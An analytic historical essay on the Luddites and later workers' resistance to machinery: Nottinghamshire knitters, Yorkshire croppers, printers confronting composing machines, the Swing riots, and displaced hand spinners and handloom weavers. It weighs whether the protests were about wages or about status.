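After the attacks resumed in November, hosiers met and moved their prices closer to what the workers wanted. Some silk hosiers added sixpence a pair for black silk stockings. The workers published an address of thanks listing the firms that had signed, which Randall takes to imply that those firms' property was now safe. On 4 December the hosiers also offered to consider the workers' other grievances if the disorder ended. Violence declined after these negotiations, then increased again when it became clear that many hosiers would ignore any agreement.

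The season may also have contributed to the summer lull. Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, accepts that the lull came mainly from the hosiers' concessions. But he also cites two London magistrates, sent to Nottingham by the government, who thought that summer made the poor more comfortable and that short nights gave less opportunity for mischief. East Midlands Luddism was mostly a winter activity, and several attacks took place in the weeks just after the March agreement. Daylight does not easily explain the December pause, when the nights were longest, but that pause was brief.

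When direct action failed, the knitters asked Parliament to regulate the trade. In April 1812 their leader, Gravener Henson, and a committee collected more than 10,000 signatures within days for a law "preventing frauds and abuses" in framework knitting. Henson publicly criticised machine-breaking, although many officials suspected that he was Ned Ludd. Randall doubts that the petitioners and the frame-breakers were separate groups, since the villages where people signed had refused to give up a single frame-breaker, though the signatures don't prove that the petitioners approved of the attacks.

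A parliamentary committee examined the knitters' case, and for a while they had some hope. Henson thought their only opponents were "Dr Smith's Disciples", the followers of the free-market economist Adam Smith. But sporadic violence helped the hosiers. In April two men shot and wounded a hosier, William Trentham, who was said to have cut two women's wages and told them to complain to Ned Ludd. Free-market supporters in Parliament removed most of the bill's content, and in July the Lords rejected it. Lord Sidmouth hoped that nobody would attempt a bill on such a principle again.

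### Yorkshire and Lancashire: removing the machine

The Yorkshire croppers had no charter, and their one protective law was the old ban on the gig mill. While Parliament held inquiries in 1803 and 1806, they and the small clothiers tried to keep such laws in force. The owners of the large new mills campaigned for repeal and won it in 1809. Randall thinks mill owners such as Cartwright and Horsfall took the repeal as permission to mechanise as they liked, and that the croppers no longer saw any point in talking to people who had stopped listening.

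Yorkshire Luddites made harsher demands. A letter to a Mr Smith, who owned a finishing shop near Holmfirth, told him to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" by the end of the following week. If he didn't, at least 300 men would come to destroy the frames and burn his buildings. The writer did not name a wage at which Smith could keep the frames. Binfield suggests the charter may have kept the Nottinghamshire knitters moderate, though he admits this would be hard to demonstrate.

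The croppers could still be selective. At Honley, James Brook had bought a shearing frame but taken it apart because he feared an attack. The Luddites smashed the frame and left all his other shears undamaged. Elsewhere they broke shears too, either because they were less careful or because they had other reasons. They destroyed thirty pairs at Francis Vickerman's workshops in Huddersfield. A servant at Linthwaite, whose sworn statement The National Archives reproduces, saw them break ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine. They warned the household that they would blow up the premises if they returned and found any machinery set up. Some of these shears may have been parts for shearing frames, which used shears much like the croppers' own.

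So the croppers did oppose the machine itself, like the Luddites of popular legend, but their objection was no less substantive for that. A knitter could earn a living on a wide frame if the hosier paid him enough, whereas a cropper expected the shearing frame to leave him without work. Given that expectation, it was reasonable for him to want to get rid of the frame, whether or not he was right.

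Weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire also tried to negotiate limits on power looms before attacking the machines, but the manufacturers refused. In April 1812 "General Justice" wrote to Thomas Garside, a Stockport manufacturer, about the machines in his factory that prepared yarn for power looms. The writer had meant to burn down the building but had decided that this would harm the "Industrious Masters" who rented other parts of it. The writer instead gave Garside seven days to remove the machines, under threat of arson.

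Other weavers in the same region rejected this kind of action. In May 1808, after Parliament refused them a minimum wage, weavers and other inhabitants of Royton, near Manchester, published a handbill blaming their distress on the war. They wanted peace and advised fellow workers to give up their protest and go home. They were poor and worked in the same threatened trade, so neither fact can fully explain why others turned to violence. People's beliefs about the cause of their distress probably mattered too, although four years of falling trade may also have changed some minds in Royton.

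### How far it was about machinery

Hobsbawm wrote that the East Midlands movement of 1811–12 was not "directed against new machinery at all", but Randall saw a common resistance to labour-saving technology as the single defining feature of Luddism.

People at the time disagreed as well. The *Nottingham Review* insisted that men were breaking frames because of the goods made on them, not because the frames were of "any new construction". The Duke of Newcastle, who was responsible for order in the county, told the government that a newly invented machine let manufacturers employ women in place of men. He was wrong about the invention, since the wide frame was about thirty-five years old, but its use for stockings was much more recent.

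Hobsbawm therefore goes too far. The knitters may not have objected to a new machine, but they did object to a new, labour-saving use of an old one. Otherwise the two historians disagree less than they seem to. Randall says that Nottinghamshire fits his definition least well, because the knitters were mainly defending custom and piece rates, and Hobsbawm counted the shearmen's campaigns among the few really widespread attacks on machinery. The answer to whether the Luddites opposed machines therefore differs between Nottingham's knitters and Huddersfield's shearmen.

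### From selective targeting to motive

Revisionists infer the Luddites' motives from their choice of targets. The Luddites could have broken every machine within reach, but they broke some and left others. The broken machines were linked to something the workers complained about, such as low pay or poor goods. Revisionists argue that nothing else explains the choice as well, so the complaint was probably the real reason.

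The attackers could have done more damage. The men who spared the ordinary frames at Bulwell were inside the hosier's house and angry enough to smash his furniture. Robert Baker, the magistrate, noted that the frame-breakers seldom took other property, although they had every chance to. When one of them carried off some cloths at Clifton, somebody returned the cloths the next day.

It is less certain that the broken frames had the fault in question. In January 1812 armed, masked men broke five frames in the workshop of George Ball, a framework knitter at Lenton, near Nottingham. Four belonged to Ball and one to a hosier, Francis Braithwaite. A reward poster, which The National Archives also reproduces, carried a statement by Ball's workmen. They certified the prices they had received and said that neither man had ever "abated" them, which probably means cut their pay. They also said they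 had never complained of Ball or had any reason to.

The workmen may have said what their employers wanted, since Braithwaite was putting up £125 of the £200 reward, but contradicting the Luddites in public was dangerous. The attackers may have had a different complaint against Ball or made a mistake. Baker admitted that some attacks had no traceable motive, but he thought resentment against hosiers who underpaid was "the leading feature".

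One case like Ball's barely weakens the argument, but many would refute it. To find out how common such cases were, a historian would need to know what share of the full-price frames and what share of the cheap ones the Luddites broke in each village. Roberts reports that too little evidence survives even to count the frames broken in each attack. The best-known examples may also make the Luddites look more selective than they were, because historians remember the attacks in which the crowd chose its targets deliberately.

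Roberts gives another reason to doubt this picture, arguing that historians made Nottinghamshire Luddism look more moderate than it was by concentrating on the knitters' trade disputes and on the minority who wrote things down. Just under a quarter of the Luddite incidents he counted were not frame-breaking, and half of those were arson. He found seventeen cases of arson between October 1811 and February 1812, but only fourteen threatening letters. People burned haystacks and barns, and broke into a windmill to sabotage its machinery.

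This is stronger evidence that the Luddites lacked restraint than that they lacked purpose. Roberts says that many of these acts punished known opponents of the Luddites, or farmers and millers who charged too much for food. Hungry knitters had an obvious reason to resent millers, but it was not the grievance in Ludd's song. Roberts also points out that none of the knitters' trade grievances was new in 1811, so those grievances can explain which frames the knitters broke but not why they started that year. He attributes the timing partly to the enclosure of land, meagre poor relief and rising prices, which left village families with fewer other ways to get by.

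The hardest step is to rule out status as the real reason for the choice of targets. People with little training could make stockings on the wide frame, so a knitter worried about his status would have singled it out just as one worried about his wages would. Either motive could also explain why the ordinary frames at Bulwell were spared and why some frames were later destroyed because women worked them.

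The attacks on ordinary frames are more informative. By late November 1811 Luddites were also breaking frames whose owners paid reduced prices, and the January declaration threatened any frame whose worker was paid in goods. A trained man making proper stockings for low pay threatened the trade's wages, because other hosiers would have to match the lower price, but he didn't threaten its exclusivity. Together with the lull after the hosiers restored the old rates, this is good evidence that pay mattered in its own right. It doesn't rule out that rank mattered too, and Hobsbawm included dignity in what the workers were defending.

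Many of the people involved also had no rank in the trade to lose. Randall notes that neither of the men fatally wounded at Rawfolds was a cropper or worked in wool at all. The dead at Middleton included miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. They could have been there because of food prices, politics or loyalty to their neighbours, but not to protect their own standing as weavers. Hobsbawm found that employers objected too, with merchants and woollen manufacturers in Rossendale passing resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed them. Small masters had their own reason to object, since the machines strengthened their largest competitors.

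At most, the Luddites' careful choice of targets shows that they had a purpose, not that they were right. The men who shot William Horsfall had also chosen him carefully, and a crowd can single out the machine that threatens its wages even when everybody else would gain from keeping it. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes the West Riding crowd as "carefully discriminating" because it concentrated on the parts of buildings that held shearing frames and gig mills. The same passage treats the crowd's cause as hopeless, on the grounds that the machines did cheaper and better work and that Parliament had already rejected the croppers' position.

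## Skilled trades that kept others out

Workers who choose their targets carefully may be protecting their wages or a privilege. In 2012 Richard Jones, a research student at Cambridge, argued that the Luddites were protecting a privilege. He studied trial documents, parliamentary papers, Home Office reports and oral testimony, mostly about Yorkshire, and concluded that they were "elite craftspeople" rather than downtrodden labourers. According to the University of Cambridge (2012), he based this partly on there never having been more than a couple of thousand Luddites in a textile industry that employed a million. He also argued that croppers, who had to serve a seven-year apprenticeship before they could practise their trade and whose position was protected by old laws, tended to come out feeling "that they were owed a living".

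Jones added that many unskilled workers had lost their jobs to machines long before 1811 and so had little reason to join an uprising on the croppers' behalf. If he is right, the Luddites were defending a closed trade against the people it shut out as well as against machines. Other skilled trades certainly did this, and printers left the fullest record of it. Demands to keep people out are the strongest evidence that status lay behind resistance to machinery, but they are hard to interpret because limiting entry also kept up members' pay.

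### How privileged the Luddites were

*At War with the Facts* (Brooke and Holland, 2012) is an angry reply to Jones by a Huddersfield historian, the writer of the Luddite Bicentenary site and a campaign group. They accept that the croppers were privileged in a sense, since they earned higher wages and had some power in the industry. They deny that this was true of framework knitters or handloom weavers, who were already very poor.

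Brooke and Holland also dispute Jones's view that most attacks involved four to ten people. They reply that witnesses who gave a figure for the first attacks around Huddersfield put it between 16 and 30, and that some witnesses counted up to 300 people at a mill in Horbury a few days before the assault on Rawfolds. Brooke and Holland are hardly neutral, but the dispute probably matters less than they and Jones suppose. Few people take part in a serious crime even when thousands support it, so the size of a crowd is poor evidence of its members' rank.

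Earnings are better evidence, and in Nottinghamshire they don't fit Jones's description. According to Roberts, about two-thirds of knitters there worked in the coarser, badly paid branches of the trade. Joseph Woolley, a knitter who left an autobiography, made nearly a pound a week in good times, almost three times what a knitter in those branches earned, and he was not a Luddite. His case alone proves little, but lace workers also generally earned more than stocking knitters, and very few of the frames that Luddites had broken by early 1812 were lace frames. Lace workers may have had less to complain about, but if a threat to rank had been the main cause, the people with more rank should have been more prominent. Roberts also notes that much of the legalistic language in the Nottinghamshire letters, including appeals to the knitters' charter, came from lace workers. This suggests that the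 people who wrote most about their chartered rights were not the poorest, even though the frame-breaking was concentrated in the poorer trade.

Jones's interpretation therefore fits the croppers best, though even for them it is only part of the explanation. The published summary of his article *The Luddites* describes skilled workers trying "to defend their livelihoods" and also mentions the special status of some skilled labour in English law.

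### Apprentices, colts and women

The knitters' complaints about "colts", workers who had not served an apprenticeship, support Jones more directly. Macmillan's textbook *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* lists a minimum wage alongside a ban on flooding the trade with unapprenticed workers among the Luddites' demands. A minimum wage could have helped colts as much as anyone else, but they would have lost their jobs under the ban.

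Knitters had fought over entry to the trade long before anyone made cut-up stockings on a wide frame. In London around 1710, a master called Nicholson took on a great many apprentices. Unemployed journeymen broke about 100 frames belonging to him and other masters, threw them out of the windows, and beat the masters and their apprentices. History of Information's *William Felkin Reports that Luddism Began with the Destruction of Stocking Frames* quotes this account from Felkin, a historian of the hosiery trade. Binfield adds that employing so many apprentices violated the knitters' charter.

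The attackers were objecting to the number of apprentices, not their lack of training, since apprentices were there to be trained. They also had an obvious economic reason to want other people kept out, because they were unemployed and each apprentice was doing work that a journeyman might have had.

Luddites broke some frames because women worked them. The same difficulty arises here, since Binfield says employers put women on the machines to drive down wages. Some of the anger may have been on women's behalf, if the men who shot the hosier Trentham were punishing him for cutting women's pay.

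### The first composing machines

Printers' motives are easier to study because their unions published rules and pay scales, and their journals printed the arguments for both. These printers were compositors, or typesetters, who picked metal letters out of a case by hand and arranged them in lines. Jarrige calls them an aristocracy of labour in *The Gender of the Machine* (2007). In Paris in the 1840s, they earned about twice as much as the men who ran the mechanical presses.

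In 1840 two industrialists, Young and Delcambre, patented a typesetting machine in London called the pianotype. Pressing a key released a letter from a tube, and the letters slid down to form a line. One person worked the keyboard, another spaced the lines by hand to equal length, and a third put the used letters back. Because the machine still needed three people, most of the saving had to come from hiring lower-paid workers. The jury at the 1844 Paris industrial exhibition estimated that replacing men with women and children would save 4 to 5 francs on typesetting that normally cost 17.50. In London the inventors tried male operators for several months, found that this was hardly profitable, and advertised for young women to do work that was "genteel, light, and sedentary".

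Typesetters gave many reasons for opposing the pianotype. *L'Atelier*, a Paris newspaper written by workers, listed its technical faults and then condemned inventors for always counting on women and children to operate their machines. Others said that women would read unsuitable texts, hear coarse language from the men and lose their femininity. In 1849 the Paris typographers' society adopted a rule that excluded women from typesetting on grounds of morality and the good of the trade, and set no wage at which they could be admitted.

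By the 1860s, Paris typesetters were giving pay as their reason for opposing women in the trade. Their delegates to the London exhibition of 1862 said they were fighting "an instrument for lowering salaries" and opposed every underpaid typesetter, regardless of age or sex. In 1867 a commission of the society agreed to accept women who had served an apprenticeship and had the same pay and working conditions as men. If the typesetters meant this, their objection was to low pay.

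Around 1860 the printer Paul Dupont took detailed precautions to keep his women's workshops away from the men, which should have dealt with most of the moral danger that typesetters had described. Yet in December 1876 several dozen typesetters went on strike at another Paris firm because it had set up workshops staffed only by women. Separating the sexes evidently did not satisfy them, so morality was probably not their main reason. The strike doesn't show that status was the main reason either, because a separate workshop could undercut men's pay just as well as a mixed one.

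Typesetters resisted the pianotype, a composing machine, by putting pressure on employers and sometimes refusing to work for them, but they never broke the machines. Jarrige thinks this pressure did a good deal to keep the pianotype out. French print shops were also very small, with an average of eleven workers in 1851 outside Paris and the Rhône, and one expert at the time thought composing machines could never save more than 25 to 30 percent. Many master printers may have decided the machine wasn't worth the trouble.

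### The linotype

The linotype, which Ottmar Mergenthaler patented in 1885, succeeded where the pianotype had failed. It cast each line of type from molten lead, so nobody had to return the letters to their cases afterwards. Its keyboard resembled a typewriter's, and newspaper owners hoped to employ women on it as they employed women typists. *Defending "The Art Preservative"* (Burr, 1993) examines the response of the International Typographical Union, which represented compositors in the United States and Canada.

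The union wanted to control the machine rather than stop it. In 1889 it resolved that only "practical printers" should run typesetting machines and that its local branches should set the pay. A union report also recommended a working day of at most eight hours, because running the machines was more tiring than setting type by hand. Burr reads this as a hint that only men were strong enough for the job. If so, it was a weak argument, since typesetting had always been fairly light work that needed quick fingers.

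In September 1892 the Toronto branch set a rate of $15 a week for machine operators. The owner of the Toronto *News* refused to pay it, locked out his compositors and replaced them with non-union operators, several of them women. The union won, and under the settlement the paper would choose union men to learn the machine for six weeks at $12 a week. Any of them who could then set 100,000 ems a week (an em is a printer's unit of measurement) would earn $14 and replace a non-union operator. Around the same time, the branch's correspondent warned readers of the union's journal about "that coming curse — the incompetent compositress".

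This settlement weakens the case that the union was only protecting standards. The union's rules required a five-year apprenticeship, but its own members had six weeks to learn the machine. A beginner would have needed longer, because the members already knew how to space a line and correct a proof, but it is hard to believe that a beginner would have needed five years.

By 1901 women made up only 3.7 percent of machine operators in the union's survey of American and Canadian cities. Burr also finds that the linotype displaced very few men, because many learned to run it and others kept setting books and advertisements by hand. She concludes that male printers put their interests as men ahead of their interests as workers when they could have joined with the women against the employers.

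In France too, the union accepted the linotype once it had some control over who used it. Jarrige reports that in 1900 the French printing federation decided that operators had to come from a firm's existing typesetters and have served a normal apprenticeship. One master printer, himself a union member, had already hoped that composing machines would drive women out of the print shop. Typesetters had resisted an earlier keyboard machine that came with low-paid women operators, but they accepted the linotype when the jobs operating it were reserved for them. The linotype was also a far better machine, which must have made resistance look less promising.

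Printers wanted to keep out other groups besides women. In *neither boy nor man*, Pelletier (2026) examines eight Canadian printing journals from 1860 to 1900. In the journals' stories, poems and jokes, compositors presented typesetting as work for skilled, intelligent white men, and treated half-trained apprentices, amateurs, women, and Black, Indigenous and Chinese compositors as threats. Pelletier thinks these fears were mostly misplaced, because the real danger to their jobs came from the economics of the industry. Concern about wages can explain why a trade would want to shut people out, but it explains less well why the trade would shut out these groups in particular, although employers did tend to pay them less.

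### When typesetting became typing

In the 1970s London newspapers began to replace the linotype with computer typesetting, or photocomposition. The sociologist Cynthia Cockburn studied compositors at four newspaper firms between 1979 and 1981. All the compositors were men, and many had retrained for the new system. Her book *Brothers* (1983) draws on interviews with fifty skilled print craftsmen, according to Blackwell's.

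Many compositors missed the old work even though they still had jobs. *The Technology of Production*, which discusses Cockburn's findings, says they felt emasculated. Linotype work had involved hot metal, dirt and physical effort. The new work was done on paper, looked like typing and belonged in an office, so they didn't think of it as real work.

The last chapter of Cockburn's book describes conflicts that she pieced together from several men's experiences. The Portuguese translation, *Os homens e a geração de mudanças* (Cockburn, 1998), tells of a compositor who had always thought himself better than the less skilled workers in other unions, whom compositors called "Natties". This belief helped him justify his union's efforts to keep them out. During the dispute over photocomposition, he took a temporary job as a milkman and felt degraded by it. He then went back to work that others considered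 less skilled, and found that he looked down on people like himself.

Another compositor believed that men had a natural right to the secure, well-paid jobs because they had families to support. After he married an educated woman who loved her work, he got angry at men who wanted to deny her equal pay. But at the newspaper he still supported a union that resisted women's claims to craft jobs and equal pay.

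This is probably the best evidence that a loss of rank hurts in its own right. These men had retrained and still had work, but they felt diminished by what it had become. They also had good reason to worry about their livelihoods. Photocomposition let journalists and advertising staff type their copy straight into a computer, and by the end of the 1980s newspaper owners had defeated the compositors with the help of new laws against the unions.

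The men's actions are harder to explain by rank alone. According to *The Technology of Production*, they fought for the sole right to use the new keyboards, and so kept less skilled women out. If they had cared only about esteem, they would have had little reason to fight for work they found demeaning, but that was where the jobs were. Letting women in would also have confirmed that it was women's work, though, so concern for jobs and concern for esteem could both lead to the same demand.

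### Skill as property

A cropper could have argued that he had given up seven years to learn his trade, and that in return the law and custom of the time gave him a right to practise it that other people didn't have. On this view his skill was a kind of property, like a field he had bought and lived off, and an employer who gave the work to an untrained man was taking that property without paying for it. Put this way, the croppers' claim sounds less spoiled than it does in Jones's phrase about being owed a living.

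This makes the objection more substantive than it first appears, whether or not the man was also proud of his skill. A historian can check how long he trained, how much more he earned than an untrained worker, and how much of that difference he lost.

A tradesman's skill was valuable partly because the rule of his trade kept others from using theirs. Men who had not served an apprenticeship also had labour to sell, as did women whom no master would take as apprentices. Being counted as skilled depended on more than training. In the introduction to *Women Workers and Technological Change in Europe*, de Groot and Schrover (1995) argue that workers won the label through collective effort, often by excluding outsiders. In hosiery, women closed the toes of stockings, a demanding job that took experience to do well at speed. People treated the ability as natural, as if mothers passed it on to daughters,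 so it did not earn the women the standing that men got from an apprenticeship.

Burr found that feeding paper into a press, once unskilled work for women and boys, came to be called skilled as grown men stayed in the job. This happened as presses grew larger and faster in the 1880s and 1890s. In 1897 the pressmen's journal announced that "a feeder is a skilled workman" and argued for higher pay, partly because many feeders now had families. In 1905 the journal complained that women were competing with boys for these jobs and asked "how to get rid of their encroachment".

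If skill is property, the natural remedy for its loss is compensation. A cropper could in principle have accepted a pension, or a well-paid job on the shearing frame, and let anyone else learn to use the frame. If he had refused every such offer and insisted that nobody else do the work, he would have been defending more than the value of his training.

### What the objectors would have accepted

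For the other trades, the question is also whether pay, training or rules about how the machine was used could have met their demands, or whether only keeping other workers out would have. The demands, as the trades stated them, divide as follows.

| Who made the demand | What they wanted | What would have met it |
|---|---|---|
| London knitters, about 1710 | Fewer apprentices | Keeping others out |
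| Nottinghamshire knitters, 1811 | A return to the old prices | Pay |
| Paris typographers' society, 1849 | No women typesetters | Keeping others out |
| Paris typographers' commission, 1867 | Equal pay, equal conditions and an apprenticeship for women | Pay and training |
| International Typographical Union, 1889 | Only practical printers on typesetting machines | Training |
| International Typographical Union, 1889 | A day of eight hours at most on the machines | Terms of use |
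| Pressmen's journal, 1905 | No women in the pressroom | Keeping others out |

The demands for pay and training were sometimes less fair than they look. In 1887 a vice-president of the Toronto compositors' branch told a royal commission that his union had no objection to women who came in on "equal terms". Another member then explained that women didn't usually get the same rate as men, and that employers put them straight to work instead of training them as they did boys. Few women could therefore meet the union's terms.

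Equal pay could also keep women out. Bookbinders' unions organised women from 1892, and their president, Robert Glockling, said in 1910 that if women got equal pay, the men would have no objection to their "taking our place". The superintendent of a magazine bindery told an investigator that he could put a woman on the cutting machine if he paid her $18 a week, but saw no good reason to do so. As long as employers thought like this, the men could support equal pay with little risk of losing their jobs to women.

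That doesn't make the offer dishonest. It was employers who refused to train women or pay them the full rate, and a union that let them hire women for less would have helped cut its own members' wages. In 1901, 166 of the 265 women who operated machines belonged to the typographical union, but membership didn't put them on the same footing as the men. In 1895 the Toronto branch tried Margaret Aitken for working through a strike and expelled her, though she said that a woman could not get back into work as quickly as a man could.

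*The Process of Occupational Sex-Typing*, a study of British clerical work, argues that most campaigns against women workers had an ordinary economic purpose. Unions raised wages by making workers scarce, and excluding women could halve the number of people available. The study adds that only a few strong crafts, such as printing, had enough control over entry to attempt this. Other workers, such as handloom weavers, might have wanted to close their trades too, so an exclusionary rule may be better evidence of a trade's power than of its members' anxiety about rank.

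Keeping workers scarce could backfire. Workers whom a union had excluded were often willing to break its strikes, and in 1862 several Paris employers used women in this way. Glockling wanted women in the union so that employers could not use them to undercut the men. His members had less choice than the compositors, because women already did much of the work in binderies, and his members still reserved the best jobs for men. But their example shows that a trade could protect its wages without shutting women out of the union. The unions of Nottingham's framework knitters and lace-machine hands are harder to explain by economics alone. The University of Nottingham says that they were reluctant to give equal pay or status to women or Asian workers. A union that feared only undercutting should have wanted those workers to earn as much as everyone else.

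A ban with no conditions, like the Paris rule of 1849, is the strongest evidence that a trade was defending its status, because it would have excluded even a woman who had served an apprenticeship and cost her employer as much as a man. The typesetters' fears about their wages still had some basis. The exhibition jury of 1844, which gave the pianotype a silver medal, also expected the savings to come from replacing typesetters with women and children.

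## Whether the machines did the harm that protesters alleged

The jury of 1844 had to forecast what a composing machine would do to printers' wages. Economic historians can measure a machine's effects afterward if they can find places that had it and otherwise similar places that didn't. They use this comparison to test whether the harm was real, while Hofstadter's critics had asked for a similar one to test a motive.

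Farm labourers are a useful first case because they had little status to defend. In the Swing riots of 1830–32, the largest wave of unrest in nineteenth-century England, they broke threshing machines, burned barns and ricks, and demanded higher wages. Threatening letters carried the name of Captain Swing, a fictitious figure like Ned Ludd. More than 3,000 incidents took place across 45 counties, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

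### Threshing machines and winter work

Threshing loosens grain from its husk. Men did it by hand with flails for much of the winter, when farms had little other work. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) estimate that threshing provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A Canterbury landowner whose parish had no machines counted 23 barns there and thought they would keep at least fifteen men threshing until May. With a horse-driven machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much.

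No official list of threshing machines exists, so Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, mostly for farms that came with a machine. They added the machines that agricultural surveyors had described county by county, then compared these records with a list of riots drawn from court records and newspapers. Their data cover 9,674 parishes in England and Wales, about 5 percent of which had a recorded machine.

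The chance of at least one riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent in parishes without one. Other differences between the parishes could explain some of that gap, so Caprettini and Voth controlled for population density, the share of people in farming, the ratio of men to women, and the distance from the first riot and from the nearest town with a newspaper. With these controls, each recorded machine was still associated with about 0.4 more riots.

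People rioted more where there were machines, but the harm they alleged might have been imaginary. If the machines took winter work, winter unemployment should have been higher where farmers used them than elsewhere, with no difference in summer. Caprettini and Voth find this pattern in returns from a government inquiry into poor relief, published in 1834. They give winter unemployment as 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, and find no effect in summer.

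Those two figures appear to be mislabelled. Average winter unemployment in the data for *Rage against the Machines* was 12.8 percent, and the paper's appendix describes 5.5 points as the average amount by which winter unemployment exceeded summer unemployment. A machine added about two points to that gap. The inquiry came after the riots, and only 574 parishes gave usable answers for both seasons. Still, this is direct evidence of the harm, and it came from parish returns rather than from the rioters.

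### Why the soil matters

Farmers chose whether to buy a machine, and they may have avoided buying one where they expected trouble. Parishes with machines would then have been calmer to begin with, and simply comparing them with parishes without machines would understate how much unrest the machines caused. Something else, such as a harsh local landlord, might also have led to both machines and riots.

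Neither problem would arise if farmers had drawn lots for the machines. To approximate a lottery, Caprettini and Voth looked for what economists call an instrument, something that affected who got a machine but had no other effect on riots. They chose heavy, clay-rich soil. British clay tended to hold water, which made wheat harder to grow, and wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit. Farmers on clay therefore had less reason to buy a machine. The temper of the local labourers also had no influence on where the clay was.

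Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. After controlling for the other differences, they had 0.034 fewer machines and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, the difference of 0.034 machines must account for the whole difference of 0.218 riots, or about 6.4 riots per machine.

This is about sixteen times the simple estimate. Caprettini and Voth think the simple estimate is too low, partly because farmers avoided machines where labourers were likely to riot, and partly because their data omit most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. The simple comparison therefore counts many parishes with machines as having none, which makes parishes with and without machines look more alike than they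 were.

The missing machines also make the higher estimate too high, because the difference of 0.034 machines between heavy and light soil counts only recorded machines. If about one machine in nine was recorded on both soils, the true difference was about 0.3 machines, and each machine caused about 0.7 riots. This rough correction brings the two estimates much closer together.

Neither estimate, 6.4 riots per machine or 0.4, can be taken literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots. If each machine caused 6.4 riots, those machines would account for 0.39 riots per parish, more than took place, while at 0.4 they would account for less than a tenth of the total. The soil evidence gives good reason to think that machines caused riots, but it doesn't establish how many.

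Even that depends on soil having affected unrest only through machines. Heavy-soil parishes did not differ noticeably from the others in poor relief, occupations or the share of land under cereals, and they had about as many riots before 1830. Caprettini and Voth also calculate that the effect of machines would remain statistically significant unless soil directly accounted for about three-quarters of its link with riots. But the similarity in earlier riots can't rule out a cause peculiar to 1830. The harvest of 1829 had failed, and if it failed worst for wheat, labourers on light soil would have suffered more with or without machines.

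### Income or rank

Men would have rioted where there were machines whether their grievance was lost wages or wounded pride. The two explanations differ more clearly on where the riots should have been worst.

If the labourers were worried about income, a machine should have caused less unrest where they could find other work. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from fifteen manufacturing centres. In the more distant half, each recorded machine was associated with 0.54 more riots, compared with 0.17 in the nearer half. Their appendix shows nearly the same average number of riots in both halves, although they say that parishes near the centres had fewer protests. Being near a centre seems to have weakened the link between machines and riots without reducing the total number of riots.

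There is less reason to expect this result if the labourers were defending their rank. Horses, women and boys worked the new machines, and a man who felt degraded by that would presumably have felt just as degraded near a town. But he might have minded less if he could leave for a better job, so the result favours the income explanation without ruling out rank.

The evidence on enclosure, which turned common land into private property, is harder to interpret. In parishes where much land had been enclosed, each machine was associated with 0.62 more riots, compared with 0.22 where there had been less enclosure. The heavily enclosed parishes also had more riots overall. Labourers had often kept a cow or a few sheep on the commons, and losing the commons left them dependent on wages. But owning a cow also gave a man higher standing in the village, so enclosure lowered both income and rank. Caprettini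 and Voth regard both comparisons as only suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups.

The rioters' other actions also suggest that income mattered most. Each recorded machine was associated with about 0.1 more attacks on threshing machines and 0.3 more incidents of other kinds, such as arson and threatening letters. According to Aidt, Leon and Satchell's *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (2021), the rioters mostly wanted higher wages, more work, and wages kept separate from poor relief. The riots faded partly because farm work picked up as winter ended, which could restore labourers' wages but would have done less for their status. A harsher government and a shortage of remaining targets also contributed.

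### The hand spinners

A much larger loss of work had already begun among women. *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider's summary of his 2026 journal article, estimates that around 1770 spinning wool, cotton or flax on a wheel at home employed about 8 percent of the British population, or some 700,000 people. Nearly all were women, and the rest were children. Between 1760 and 1830, machines increased each spinner's output more than a hundredfold, and by the 1830s factories had taken over the trade.

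There were no national unemployment figures, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources that described what work women could get. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he reported on. The 1834 inquiry into poor relief received replies from 1,563 parishes. In 34 percent of them women had little or irregular work, and in 14 percent they had none. Nineteen percent reported that women's work was seasonal, including some that also reported little or irregular work.

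Young may have visited more prosperous places than the ones that replied in the 1830s, so Schneider also compared the places that appear in both sources. In Young's time, only one of them had little or irregular work for women, and more than 40 percent had spinning. By the 1830s, none reported any spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

Matching the places does not show that machines caused the whole decline. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) points out that demand for labour on arable farms was falling too. But it also notes that parishes mentioned the loss of spinning even though the inquiry had asked only about work in general. These replies are better evidence than a spinner's petition would have been, because they did not come from the people who had lost the work.

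In principle the women could have moved to the factories, which in the 1790s paid perhaps twice what hand spinners had typically earned, but there were far fewer jobs there. In 1851 the factories that replaced hand spinning employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. The early mills also stood beside rivers in the Peak District and south-west Lancashire, whereas women had spun at home all over Britain, fitting the work around harvests and children. Schneider can't say how many women found other work, but finds that reports of unemployment and underemployment continued into the 1830s.

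### The handloom weavers

Spinning machines ruined the spinners but at first enriched the weavers, who were needed to weave the cheap yarn. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that the number of cotton handloom weavers grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. In 1768, a weaver earned about 70 percent of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817, weavers earned on average nearly twice what they would have earned at that ratio.

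Those high earnings also made it worth developing a machine to replace him. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, was only about half as fast as a good handloom weaver. It could still compete because weavers had become expensive, factories worked longer hours and hired women at lower pay, and a new machine helped prepare the yarn. Allen calculates that if weavers had still earned what they did before the boom, a power loom would have needed to be twice as fast to be profitable, a speed engineers took about twenty more years to reach.

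Weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, and their jobs disappeared in the 1830s and 1840s. Power looms wove about 5 percent of cotton cloth around 1815 and 95 percent around 1845. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) write that several hundred thousand skilled weavers were replaced by fewer power-loom workers, who earned less and worked in dangerous conditions.

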